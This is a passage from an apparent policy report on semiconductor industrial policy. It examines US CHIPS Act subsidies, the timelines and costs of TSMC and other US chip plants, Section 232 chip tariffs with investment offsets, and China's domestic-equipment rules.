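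Assessments of these policies also depend on when they are made. Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, written before the market opened, described Brazil as one of the world's major makers of microcomputers and asked how a developing country had managed it. *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil* (Batista, 2010), which compares Brazil's exports with those of other emerging economies, calls the country's reputation for industrial policies "dreadful". An assessment of Chinese wind power in early 2011, when turbines were dropping off the grid, would also have been harsher than one made today.

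The verdict can also depend on which outcome a writer studies. In *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, Beck asks whether the state gained ground against multinational companies, and finds that Brazil limited their influence for more than a decade and built up its own technical skills. This is compatible with Luzio and Greenstein's findings on prices, since a government that cared about autonomy might have accepted computers that were five years out of date. However, most of the parts in those computers still copied foreign designs, and the autonomy ended when the protection did.

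How many of Ontario's solar manufacturers survived depends on whether one counts factories or companies. Most of the factories have closed, but two of the companies are still expanding and have begun manufacturing in the United States.

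## Reports from chip plants built with US subsidies

The US CHIPS Act is only four years old, so most of the evidence on it comes from individual plants: the dates companies promised, whether they met them, and what managers told investors about costs. None of it has a comparison group.

### What the subsidies pay for

Congress appropriated $52.7 billion, of which $39 billion was for grants to build or expand chip plants. The Commerce Department expected most grants to cover 5 to 15 per cent of a project's capital cost, and it pays them in instalments as the company reaches agreed milestones. A company that gets more than $150 million must share part of any profit far above its forecast. In November 2024 the department finalised a $6.6 billion grant to TSMC, about 10 per cent of the $65 billion cost of three fabs (chip fabrication plants).

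The same law also offers a tax credit, which is worth much more than the grants. A typical grant for a $20 billion plant is about $2 billion. The credit originally returned 25 per cent of spending on a qualifying plant, or $5 billion on the same project. In 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35 per cent for plants that enter service after that year, which increases the credit to $7 billion. The credit has no overall limit, unlike the grants, which come from a fixed budget. Neither the grants nor the credit requires companies to use American inputs.

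The credit covers only plants that companies start building by 31 December 2026. *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes the attempt to extend it. On 19 November, John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states host Samsung and TSMC, introduced a Senate bill that would add five years. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wants a six-year extension. He argues that choosing a site, getting permits and building take so long that a lasting credit would attract more new plants than a higher rate that soon expires.

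A plant only has to be started by the deadline and can be finished years later. This gives every chipmaker with American plans a reason to break ground in 2026, even on plants it would otherwise have started in 2027 or 2028.

### TSMC in Arizona: promised and actual dates

In May 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act passed, TSMC announced plans for a $12 billion fab in Arizona that would make 5-nanometre (nm) chips from 2024. Names like 5 nm and 3 nm refer to generations of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers are newer. TSMC calls the generations after 2 nm A16 and A14.

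In December 2022 TSMC (2022) upgraded the first fab to 4 nm, an improved version of 5 nm, and added a second fab that would make 3 nm chips from 2026. In July 2023 the company postponed the first fab to 2025, saying it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install the machines, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. In January 2024 it postponed the second fab to 2027 or 2028. Its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said the plans for that fab depended partly on how much support the US government would provide.

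The first fab reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, the year TSMC had first promised. The second is running about a year late.

| Arizona plant | Process | Taiwan began volume production | First date given for Arizona | Actual or latest date | Years behind Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | 2020 (as 5 nm) | 2024 | Late 2024 | About 4½ |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Late 2022 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | About 4¾ |
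| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Late 2025 | By 2030 | By 2030 | About 4 |

C.C. Wei, who now runs TSMC, gave other reasons for the slow start in a talk at National Taiwan University in January 2025. He said each step needed a permit and building took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Arizona had no rules for a plant of this kind, so TSMC paid experts $35 million to help write 18,000 rules. Later fabs should avoid some of these delays and expenses because they can reuse the rules and much of the workforce.

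TSMC sped up its second Arizona fab at its customers' urging. In February 2025, Taipei Times (2025) still gave 2028 as the fab's starting date. In January 2026 TSMC moved the date to the second half of 2027, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that its American clients had urged it to hurry. By October the date was the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of that month's investor call.

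TSMC still brings fabs into production much faster in Taiwan. On the October call, it announced another 3 nm fab in the southern city of Tainan and scheduled production for the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. The second Arizona fab will have taken about four and three-quarter years from announcement to production. This comparison somewhat overstates Taiwan's advantage, because the Tainan fab joins an existing cluster and TSMC may have begun preparing for it well before the announcement.

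### Why Arizona stays behind

Arizona gets newer processes over time, but the gap with Taiwan hardly closes. Taiwan had been making 3 nm chips for two years when the first Arizona fab started. When the second starts, Taiwan will have been making 2 nm chips for almost two years and will be preparing to produce A14 in 2028.

The gap comes from company practice. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that TSMC gives priority to land in Taiwan for its newest process because that process has to ramp up close to the research teams. This fits the finding that a firm loses part of what it has learned when it moves a new process to another plant. Neither a 35 per cent tax credit nor a content rule changes that. A government that wanted the newest process at home would have to attract the research as well, and the single research centre planned for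 Arizona is a small start.

Intel probably runs the most advanced process in the United States. It put 18A, which is roughly equivalent to 2 nm, into mass production in Arizona in October 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. TSMC began 2 nm production in Taiwan at about the same time. Intel develops its processes in Oregon, so its research teams are already in the country. But Intel first used 18A for its own PC and server processors, and the big designers of AI chips still rely on TSMC.

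### Yield and output

The main technical worry about Arizona was yield, the share of chips that work, and early reports were good. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that yield in trial production at TSMC's first fab there was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The figure came from the head of TSMC's US business, who had an incentive to present it favorably. TSMC had also been refining the process in Taiwan for years, so the figure is better evidence that it can copy a mature process than that Arizona could bring up a new one.

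TSMC doesn't publish the output of each fab. Its 2020 plan was for 20,000 wafers a month, and it now says on its web page about the site that output will be in the tens of thousands. By Epoch AI's estimates, a wafer yields about 36 good dies of the size used in Nvidia's B200, which has two. At that rate, 20,000 wafers could in principle supply the dies for 360,000 B200s a month, or more than four million a year, before packaging losses. The fab's real output of AI dies is much lower because it also makes chips for phones and PCs.

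TSMC plans to expand the site into what it calls a Gigafab cluster, which would make at least 100,000 wafers a month. In 2025 Wei expected Arizona to eventually hold about 30 per cent of the company's capacity at 2 nm and beyond, which would leave most of the rest in Taiwan.

### How much more the chips cost

Estimates of Arizona's cost premium run from under 10 per cent to 50, largely because they measure different things.

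The highest estimate of the extra cost comes from Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, who said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost 50 per cent more than in Taiwan. He was drawing on the company's long experience with an older plant in Washington state, before TSMC's Arizona plant had made any chips. In 2020 Boston Consulting Group and the US chip industry's main association estimated that a new plant would cost about 30 per cent more to build and run for ten years in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. They attributed 40 to 70 per cent of that gap to foreign governments' subsidies, which the CHIPS Act has since partly matched.

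Later estimates are lower. The research firm TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona costs TSMC less than 10 per cent more than in Taiwan, because the machines account for most of the cost and cost the same everywhere. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from the Arizona fab cost her company between 5 and 20 per cent more. Her figure is the most useful for assessing a content rule because it is what a buyer pays, though AMD's contract may not be typical.

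TSMC reports the cost as a reduction in gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. On the October 2026 call, it expected its overseas plants to lower the company's margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, down from its earlier forecast of 2 to 3 points. It expected the reduction to reach 3 to 4 points over the next few years as more American fabs start up. TSMC had also lowered its 2025 forecast during that year, from 2–3 points to 1–2 points, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

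TSMC's company-wide margin is about 66 per cent, and would be 68 without the overseas plants. If those plants bring in 10 per cent of revenue, their own margin must be about 48 per cent (68 − 2 ÷ 0.10), so they spend 52 cents per dollar of sales, compared with 32 cents in Taiwan. If they bring in 5 per cent, they spend 72 cents. Either way, their cost per dollar of sales is at least 60 per cent higher than in Taiwan. Much of the difference is the cost of new plants that are not yet full, and the Japanese plant makes older chips that earn less anywhere. The subsidies probably narrow the gap by reducing the costs that TSMC records.

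Start-up costs also make profits erratic. The American subsidiary's profit fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million (about $1.3 million) in the third, according to Taiwan News, as the company prepared the second fab.

The premium hardly matters for AI chips. Even Chang's figure of 50 per cent would add only $450 to the cost of the dies in a B200, which sells for at least $30,000. Nvidia needs volume and a newer process from Arizona.

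### AI chips made in Arizona, finished in Taiwan

In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell processors made in Arizona. Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, uses a version of the 4 nm process, which the first fab runs. Nvidia designed its next generation, Rubin, for 3 nm, and Arizona won't make 3 nm chips in volume until the second fab opens in 2027.

The Arizona dies then had to go to Taiwan, because TSMC had no packaging plant in the United States. It started early construction work on its first in April 2026, together with the fourth fab, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). By then the first fab had been in volume production for more than a year. The order was the reverse in solar panels, where the United States built final assembly plants first.

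Packaging was also the scarcer step. When asked about rival packaging technology on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, Wei said that the company's own capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and that he welcomed alternatives. An extra Arizona wafer therefore does not by itself mean an extra AI chip, because it has to wait for packaging in Taiwan.

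Other companies are building packaging plants in the United States. Amkor, an American packaging company, announced a $2 billion plant in Arizona in 2023, enlarged the plan to $7 billion in October 2025 and expects to start production in early 2028. TSMC agreed in 2024 to have Amkor package some of its Arizona wafers there, including with the CoWoS process used for AI chips. Intel opened an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico in January 2024, but it uses Intel's own methods, so a chip designed for CoWoS can't be packaged there without changes.

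Even chips packaged in Arizona would need Asian memory at first, because the earliest American plant for high-bandwidth memory is due in 2028.

### $265 billion or $365 billion?

On 4 December 2026 President Trump joined Wei in Phoenix to break ground on the fifth phase of the site. Wei announced an additional $100 billion, and Trump said the total was now $365 billion. News reports, including *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026), repeated the figure.

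Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its investment "remains US$265 billion". A spokesperson explained that Wei meant the $100 billion he had already announced in July. The White House stood by $365 billion, but TSMC is the investor, and its earlier statements add up to $265 billion: $65 billion by 2024, $100 billion more in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026.

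Accounts also differ somewhat on what the money will buy. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in all. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) counts ten fabs and two packaging plants, treating all four plants added in July as fabs. On the July call, Wei said "four or more" and agreed that the number included packaging. Because packaging is the bottleneck for AI chips, the split between fabs and packaging plants matters more than the total.

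The pledge is a poor guide to output, first because it has no timetable. When two analysts asked for one in July, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace depends on the market and customers. On its website, TSMC lists six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre as current plans and describes the rest as intent.

The Arizona pledge is also large compared with what TSMC spends. The company invested $167 billion worldwide in the five years to 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its budget for 2026 is a record $60 billion to $64 billion, so the pledge equals more than four years of worldwide spending at that rate. Over the next several years TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so at most about a third of the new plants will be in the United States.

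A dollar of investment also buys less capacity at each new process node. TSMC says that equipping a line to make 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and will cost still more at A14. A pledge can therefore grow without any increase in planned wafers. TSMC's Arizona pledge rose from $12 billion in May 2020 to $265 billion in December 2026, when one of its fabs there was in volume production.

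The same caution applies to national totals. Since the CHIPS Act, companies have announced more than 160 US chip projects in 30 states, totaling over $825 billion. That sum includes operating plants, plants under construction, and plans that may depend on the tax credit surviving. It could keep growing. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC is assessing sites in Texas and discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant there. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such plant.

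### Intel, Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix

Intel announced in January 2022 that it would build two fabs in Ohio for $20 billion and start production in 2025. In February 2025 it delayed the first fab to 2030 or 2031 and the second to 2032, saying it wanted to match spending to demand. That July it slowed construction further. Intel was losing money and had won too few outside foundry customers to fill the fabs, so it had little reason to finish them.

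The government then gave up some of its leverage over the project. It had awarded Intel $7.9 billion for projects in four states, to be paid as the company met milestones. In August 2025 the administration converted unpaid grants, including money from a separate defence programme, into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. The new terms gave Intel $5.7 billion sooner than planned and removed the earlier milestones, so the money no longer depends on when the Ohio site opens. Taxpayers now gain if Intel's shares rise.

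Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and promised production in the second half of 2024. It, too, lacked customers, and delayed the start to 2026. In April 2024, the Commerce Department made a preliminary offer of up to $6.4 billion for a project of more than $40 billion that included advanced packaging. The final award in December was $4.7 billion for about $37 billion of investment, with no packaging plant. The outlook improved in July 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Taylor.

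Micron, the American memory maker, announced a $15 billion fab in Idaho in September 2022, with the first clean rooms due in 2025. By late 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027. Construction of its larger project, in New York, was due to start in 2024 and could cost $100 billion over 20 years. Environmental review and site preparation took longer than planned, and Micron broke ground in January 2026, with output expected from 2030. It also plans to package high-bandwidth memory in the United States once the Idaho fab is producing.

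In April 2024 SK Hynix announced a $3.9 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, to stack and package high-bandwidth memory from the second half of 2028, and it has since broken ground. The memory dies will come from its fabs in South Korea, so if shipments from Korea stopped, the Indiana plant would soon stop too.

| Plant | Step of the chain | Cost as first announced | Federal grant | First date for production | Actual or latest date | Delay |
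|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Processor dies, 4 nm | $12bn | $6.6bn for three fabs | 2024 | Late 2024 | None |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Processor dies, 3 nm | $40bn with the first fab | As above | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | About 1 year |
| Intel Arizona | Processor dies, 18A | $20bn for two fabs | $7.9bn for all Intel projects, part later turned into shares | 2024 | Late 2025 | About 1 year |
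| Intel Ohio | Processor dies | $20bn for two fabs | As above | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 (plan of February 2025) | 5 to 6 years |
| Samsung Taylor | Processor dies | $17bn | $4.7bn, including its Austin site | Late 2024 | 2026 (plan of 2025) | About 2 years |
| Micron Idaho | Memory dies | $15bn | $6.2bn, shared with New York | Clean rooms from 2025 | First wafers mid-2027 | 1 to 2 years |
| Micron New York | Memory dies | Up to $100bn over 20 years | As above | Late 2020s | From 2030 | Construction began 2 years late |
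| SK Hynix Indiana | Stacking and packaging memory | $3.9bn | $0.5bn | Second half of 2028 | Unchanged | None so far |

The cost column shows companies' planned spending, not a cost premium. Only TSMC's Arizona fab has been running long enough, and is similar enough to a fab in Taiwan, for anyone to estimate a premium.

### What a few plants can show

A single plant can show that something is possible. Before 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that TSMC could match its Taiwanese yields with an American workforce, and its first Arizona fab largely removed that doubt for a mature process. The fab also shows how long a new site takes when things go well. TSMC is the world's best foundry and had subsidies and eager customers, and it still needed about four and a half years to get from announcement to volume production. A government that adopts a content rule for chips today should therefore not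 expect much from new sites before 2030.

These plants can't show what the subsidy caused. Every large project in the table had access to the same tax credit, yet the delays range from none to six years. Customer demand seems to explain the differences better. TSMC had more orders than it could fill and brought its second fab forward. Samsung's schedule slipped until Tesla became a customer, and Intel postponed its Ohio plant for lack of demand. But these are only a handful of companies, and the AI boom began partway through their projects, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

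The Commerce Department and TSMC also give different reasons for the company's latest $100 billion investment. The department credits the January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan, which gives Taiwanese firms that invest relief from chip tariffs. TSMC credits demand from its American customers, and says its overseas decisions also require a "necessary level of government support". Each explanation suits the party giving it, and both may be partly right.

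The end of the tax credit could provide a better test. If Congress lets it lapse on 31 December, companies that had planned to start building plants in 2027 will have to decide whether to go ahead without it. The test would still be imperfect, because the companies that most wanted the credit have been breaking ground early to get it.

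## Tariffs on chips with relief for firms that invest in the United States

The grants and tax credits behind the new American chip plants reward firms for building in the United States, and in 2025 the government began threatening to impose tariffs on firms that don't. President Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposed a 25 per cent duty on a narrow class of AI chips from 15 January 2026. It also describes a second phase, with broader tariffs and relief for firms that invest in American production. The second phase would work as a content rule, unlike the duty now in force.

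### A narrow duty with wide exemptions

The duty rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. After investigating chips, the Commerce Department told Trump in December 2025 that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of those it needs.

Whether the duty applies to a chip depends on its total processing performance and memory bandwidth. Total processing performance, a measure used in US export controls, is the chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which memory supplies data to the chip. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* gives the limits, and The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*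 gives examples of covered chips.

| Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The duty can also apply to a board or server that contains such a chip. But the limits exclude newer chips such as Nvidia's B200, whose memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second is outside both bands.

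Even covered chips enter tariff-free for most uses in the United States. The exemptions cover data centres, repairs, research, startups, the public sector, and consumer and civil industrial uses outside data centres. The Commerce Secretary can add other uses that strengthen the American supply chain. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that the consumer and industrial exemptions are broad and aren't defined further. All the exemptions depend on where the chip will be used, so an importer can't qualify by buying American-made goods.

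The main chips still subject to the tariff are those bound for China. In January the United States began considering licences to export H200s to China case by case, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026). It still presumes it will refuse licences for chips shipped there from a third country. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has a realistic chance of a licence only if it passes through the United States, where the duty applies. The proclamation also rules out the usual refund for goods that leave again. The duty on a chip valued at $30,000 is $7,500, but it gives firms no reason to build a plant in Arizona.

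### The second phase and the Taiwan agreement

The second phase would begin once trade negotiations end. The Commerce Secretary recommended tariffs on semiconductors in general "at a rate of duty that is significant", with a tariff offset for companies that invest in American chip production or in certain parts of the supply chain. Trump has committed only to considering this. The tariffs could also cover chipmaking machines and products that contain chips.

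The best guide to how the offset might work is an agreement with Taiwan that the Commerce Department announced the day after the proclamation. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. In return, the United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent. Chipmakers would get two allowances against any future chip tariff:

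- While a firm builds an approved American plant, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free.
- Once the plant is complete, the firm can import up to 1.5 times its capacity duty-free.

Imports above the allowance would pay a reduced rate, which the announcement did not set.

### How the offset works as a content rule

A hypothetical foundry sells American customers the chips from 250,000 wafers a year, all made in Taiwan. If the second-phase duty is 25 per cent with no reduced rate, the allowance counts wafers, and the foundry pays the duty itself, it owes $4,250 on each $17,000 wafer above the allowance. Making a wafer in the United States costs an extra $3,400 if the cost is 20 per cent higher there, the top of the range AMD's chief executive gave for chips from Arizona.

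| American plant (wafers a year) | Share of US sales made there | Imports that owe duty | Duty | Extra production cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 250,000 | $1,063m | $0 | $1,063m |
| 50,000 | 20% | 125,000 | $531m | $170m | $701m |
| 100,000 | 40% | 0 | $0 | $340m | $340m |
| 150,000 | 60% | 0 | $0 | $510m | $510m |

The foundry does best by building a plant for 100,000 wafers. Any firm under these terms faces the same threshold of 40 per cent (1 ÷ 2.5), because each wafer it makes in the United States lets it import 1.5 more without paying the tariff. The offset therefore works as a domestic content rule, counted in wafers, with the tariff as the penalty for falling short.

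A plain 25 per cent tariff with no offset would push the same foundry further. It would save $850 on every wafer it moved, so it would move all 250,000. With the offset it stops at 40 per cent, since more American wafers save no more duty. The comparison reverses if American production costs 40 per cent more. An American wafer then costs an extra $6,800 and saves only $4,250 under a plain tariff, so the foundry moves nothing. Under the offset the same wafer also shelters 1.5 imported ones and saves $10,625, so the foundry builds the plant. In general,

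highest premium the firm will accept = tariff × (1 + allowance per American wafer)

which is 62.5 per cent here. An offset can therefore get a plant built where a plain tariff of the same rate could not, but firms have no reason to go past the threshold. Reduced rates above the allowance would weaken it further.

The construction allowance covers the years before any domestic plant can supply the part, which outright content rules handle badly. The foundry could keep importing all 250,000 wafers duty-free while it built its plant. But it would also gain by announcing a large plant and building it slowly. Officials could refuse the allowance, since the terms require approved construction. Still, the first wave of subsidised plants ran up to six years late, and someone would have to decide how long a late plant keeps its allowance.

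The limit might barely constrain TSMC. It plans to make at least 100,000 wafers a month in Arizona, so an allowance of 2.5 times that would be at least 250,000 a month. At Epoch AI's yields, 250,000 wafers would hold the dies for 4.5 million B200s, far more than Nvidia sells in a month. TSMC's phone and PC chips would use up part of the allowance, and officials might approve only some of the planned fabs. Still, much of the relief would go to TSMC, which already dominates foreign supply. If officials do count wafers, a plant making cheap older chips would earn the same allowance as a leading-edge plant with the same wafer capacity.

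### What the import records show

Importers paid almost none of the duty on the roughly $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao 2026). Hsiao attributes this to the data-centre exemption, but the tariff's narrow technical limits must also be part of the reason, because importers would owe nothing on a server full of B200s even without the exemption.

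A 25 per cent duty on all imports in the customs category that includes AI chips would have come to $35.8 billion in six months, nearly as much as the $39 billion Congress set aside for chip plant grants. That is an upper limit for AI chips, because the category also includes ordinary servers.

Because so few importers paid the tariff, the first phase provides almost no evidence of how buyers or chipmakers would respond to one that applied broadly. Better evidence on who benefits from the exemptions may come later, since customs could count the exempt chips. They enter under their own tariff codes at a rate of zero, according to the customs broker A.N. Deringer.

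### No second phase yet

The proclamation required negotiators to report to the president by 14 April. Section 232 lets the president take further action if negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days, a period that ended on 13 July. By January the United States already had framework agreements with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan that offered lower exposure to chip tariffs in exchange for investment, according to JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*.

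The most important deadline for AI was 1 July, when the Commerce Secretary had to update the president on the market for data-centre chips so that he could decide whether to change the duty. The department had not published a report by 27 August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. The president may have received one anyway, since the proclamation doesn't require publication. Meanwhile, companies planning American data centres could not be sure the exemption would last.

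Late in August Politico reported that officials were considering tariffs on laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers, with separate rates and quotas for each country. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, confirmed on 2 September that he favoured tying relief to investment. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes his promise that "if you build here, you don't pay". He pointed to medicines, where the government gave tariff relief to companies that made new drugs in the United States and agreed to its pricing terms. The next day South Korea's presidential office said that no details were final, according to The Korea Times' *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks* (2026).

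By early December, the administration had announced no second phase. In November, the United States announced new tariffs on countries it accuses of overproduction but left out chips because Section 232 already covers them, as 안 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*.

### Forecasts of a broad chip tariff

Because the duty itself has produced so little evidence, estimates of a broad tariff's effects have to come from simulations. In June 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes such tariffs, published one, *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (Long and Ostertag, 2026). It models tariffs on all imported chips, with no exemptions and no offset.

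For a 25 per cent tariff their calculation has four steps:

1. The average tariff on chips was already 2.4 per cent, so it rises by 22.6 percentage points. The prices of computers and other information technology rise by the same 22.6 per cent.
2. Each 1 per cent on the price cuts purchases by 1.15 per cent, so purchases fall by 26 per cent. Applied to the $48.1 billion of chips the United States imported in 2025, that is $12.5 billion.
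3. The $12.5 billion is 3.2 per cent of the country's stock of information technology equipment, which they put at $396 billion.
4. Losing 1 per cent of that stock lowers GDP by 0.06 per cent, so GDP growth falls by 0.19 percentage points in the first year.

| Tariff | Growth lost in first year | Growth lost in tenth year | GDP lost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 points | 0.17 points | $0.5 trillion |
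| 25% | 0.19 points | 0.60 points | $1.6 trillion |
| 50% | 0.40 points | 1.94 points | $4.4 trillion |

ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* estimates that a 25 per cent tariff would cost the economy more than $58 billion in its first year. That is hard to believe, because it exceeds the value of all the imports the tariff would tax. It would also mean that each dollar of equipment firms don't buy costs the economy over $4.60 in a single year.

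The third step is mostly responsible. The $396 billion comes from a share of manufacturers' equipment, and the whole country owns far more. Long and Ostertag put AI investment at 1.2 per cent of GDP in 2025, or about $370 billion in one year. Doubling the stock halves the estimated loss. So does assuming that chips make up half the price of a computer, because the first step treats them as the whole price. How much buyers respond to price, which economists usually argue about, matters much less. Using 1.3, the estimate Long and Ostertag cite from another study, instead of 1.15 raises the first-year loss only from 0.19 to 0.21 points.

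Other choices make the estimate too low for the policy officials were discussing in August. The $48.1 billion leaves out servers. In early 2026 the United States was importing processing units at a rate of $286 billion a year, about six times as much. On the other hand, the model includes no new American factories. Long and Ostertag expect tariffs to produce some, but fewer than subsidies would. The direction of their result is plausible, but its size depends mostly on which equipment and imports they count.

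In a second forecast, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated in June that ending the exemption for data centres would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. Stan reports that the association also expected firms to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity.

A 25 per cent duty on $286 billion of processing units would be about $72 billion a year. If the $90 billion includes duty payments, much of it would go to the US Treasury, and the loss to the country would be smaller. The $450 billion depends on how easily companies can build data centres in other countries. Chips can account for more than half the cost of one, so the duty would raise the cost of an American site by 13 per cent or more, while the same servers could enter another country without the duty. Only some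 companies would accept the extra cost for American power, customers or security.

The design of the offset could matter more than any of these assumptions. If TSMC's allowance covered most AI dies and the servers that contain them, few data centres would pay the duty. If the relief covered only chips that TSMC itself imports, importers of servers from Mexico or Taiwan could owe the full rate. ITIF lists eligibility among the major open questions.

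### Did tariffs draw the investment?

The administration responds to these forecasts by saying that tariffs are already bringing factories home. The White House told Politico in August that its policies had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars of chip investment. On 6 December Lutnick said American-made chips would supply half of domestic consumption, compared with less than 2 per cent when Trump took office (EconoTimes, *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand*, 2026).

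Lutnick's starting point is lower than his own department's. The figure in the proclamation is about 10 per cent, counting chips that the United States makes from start to finish. By ITIF's figures, the country accounts for 12 per cent of world chip production and uses a quarter of the world's chips, so its production equals nearly half of its use. A claim that the share has reached 50 per cent would mean little unless the government measured it the same way at the start and the end.

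The job figures have a similar problem. The White House expects the TSMC campus in Arizona to create more than 100,000 direct jobs, including 43,000 in construction, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC expects to employ about 12,000 people there once six factories are running, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026).

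TSMC's pledges are the largest, and they grew under a changing set of policies:

| Date | TSMC's total pledge for Arizona | Subsidies | Chip tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12bn | None in law yet | None |
| December 2022 | $40bn | CHIPS Act grants, 25% tax credit | None |
| 2024 | $65bn | The same, with a $6.6bn grant | None |
| March 2025 | $165bn | The same | Trump threatening them |
| July 2026 | $265bn | Tax credit now 35%, about to expire | Narrow duty, with a broader one threatened |

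Tariffs can't explain TSMC's first $65 billion, which came before the threats and includes every Arizona fab due to open before 2030. The other $200 billion came after the threats began, but AI demand was also growing very fast. The four largest American designers more than doubled their spending on AI chip components between 2024 and 2025. TSMC is also planning 13 new plants in Taiwan, which an American tariff gives it no reason to build, while demand explains the growth in both places.

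The threat could still have been a strong incentive. The foundry in the example would save about $720 million a year by building the 100,000-wafer plant, after the extra production cost. At the price TSMC first gave for Arizona, $12 billion for 20,000 wafers a month, that plant would cost about $5 billion, and the tax credit would return $1.75 billion once. A 25 per cent tariff would be worth more than the credit if it lasted more than two and a half years. Newer plants cost much more per wafer, which makes the credit worth more relative to the tariff. Firms also had reason to doubt the tariff, since it had no rate and no date.

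Intel's plans are some evidence that the threat of a tariff was not enough on its own. A tariff on imported chips would push American designers towards Intel's foundry, but in July 2025, while the Section 232 investigation was under way, Intel slowed its Ohio project because it lacked customers.

The tariff threat probably had some effect on the size and timing of the later pledges, and almost none on the plants already operating. Nobody seems to have estimated how much it contributed. The effect of the North American car rules is also hard to isolate, because most of the investment that officials credited to them was for electric vehicles, which had their own subsidies.

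## China's orders to use domestic equipment and AI chips

The United States has mostly used subsidies and the threat of tariffs to get foreign chipmakers to build plants there. China already has many chip plants and wants to change the equipment they use. In 2025 Chinese officials began requiring new plants to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese makers, and they told many data centres to use Chinese AI chips. Officials did not publish either order. By then the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, so Chinese firms already had another reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

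### The 50 per cent equipment rule

Companies need state approval to build or expand a chip plant in China. Reuters reported on 30 December 2025 (reprinted by GDN Online) that in the preceding months officials had told applicants their procurement tenders must show at least 50 per cent Chinese equipment. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they are more flexible when tools are scarce. They also relax the rule for advanced production lines, because Chinese toolmakers can't yet supply everything those lines need. One of Reuters' sources said the authorities want a share well above 50 per cent, and eventually 100 per cent.

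A chipmaker can't avoid this rule by paying a tariff or giving up a subsidy, because it can't build a plant without approval. Strict enforcement would stop construction wherever no Chinese tool exists. Leniency for advanced lines prevents this, but it also means the rule mostly affects plants making older chips, not the lines that make AI processors.

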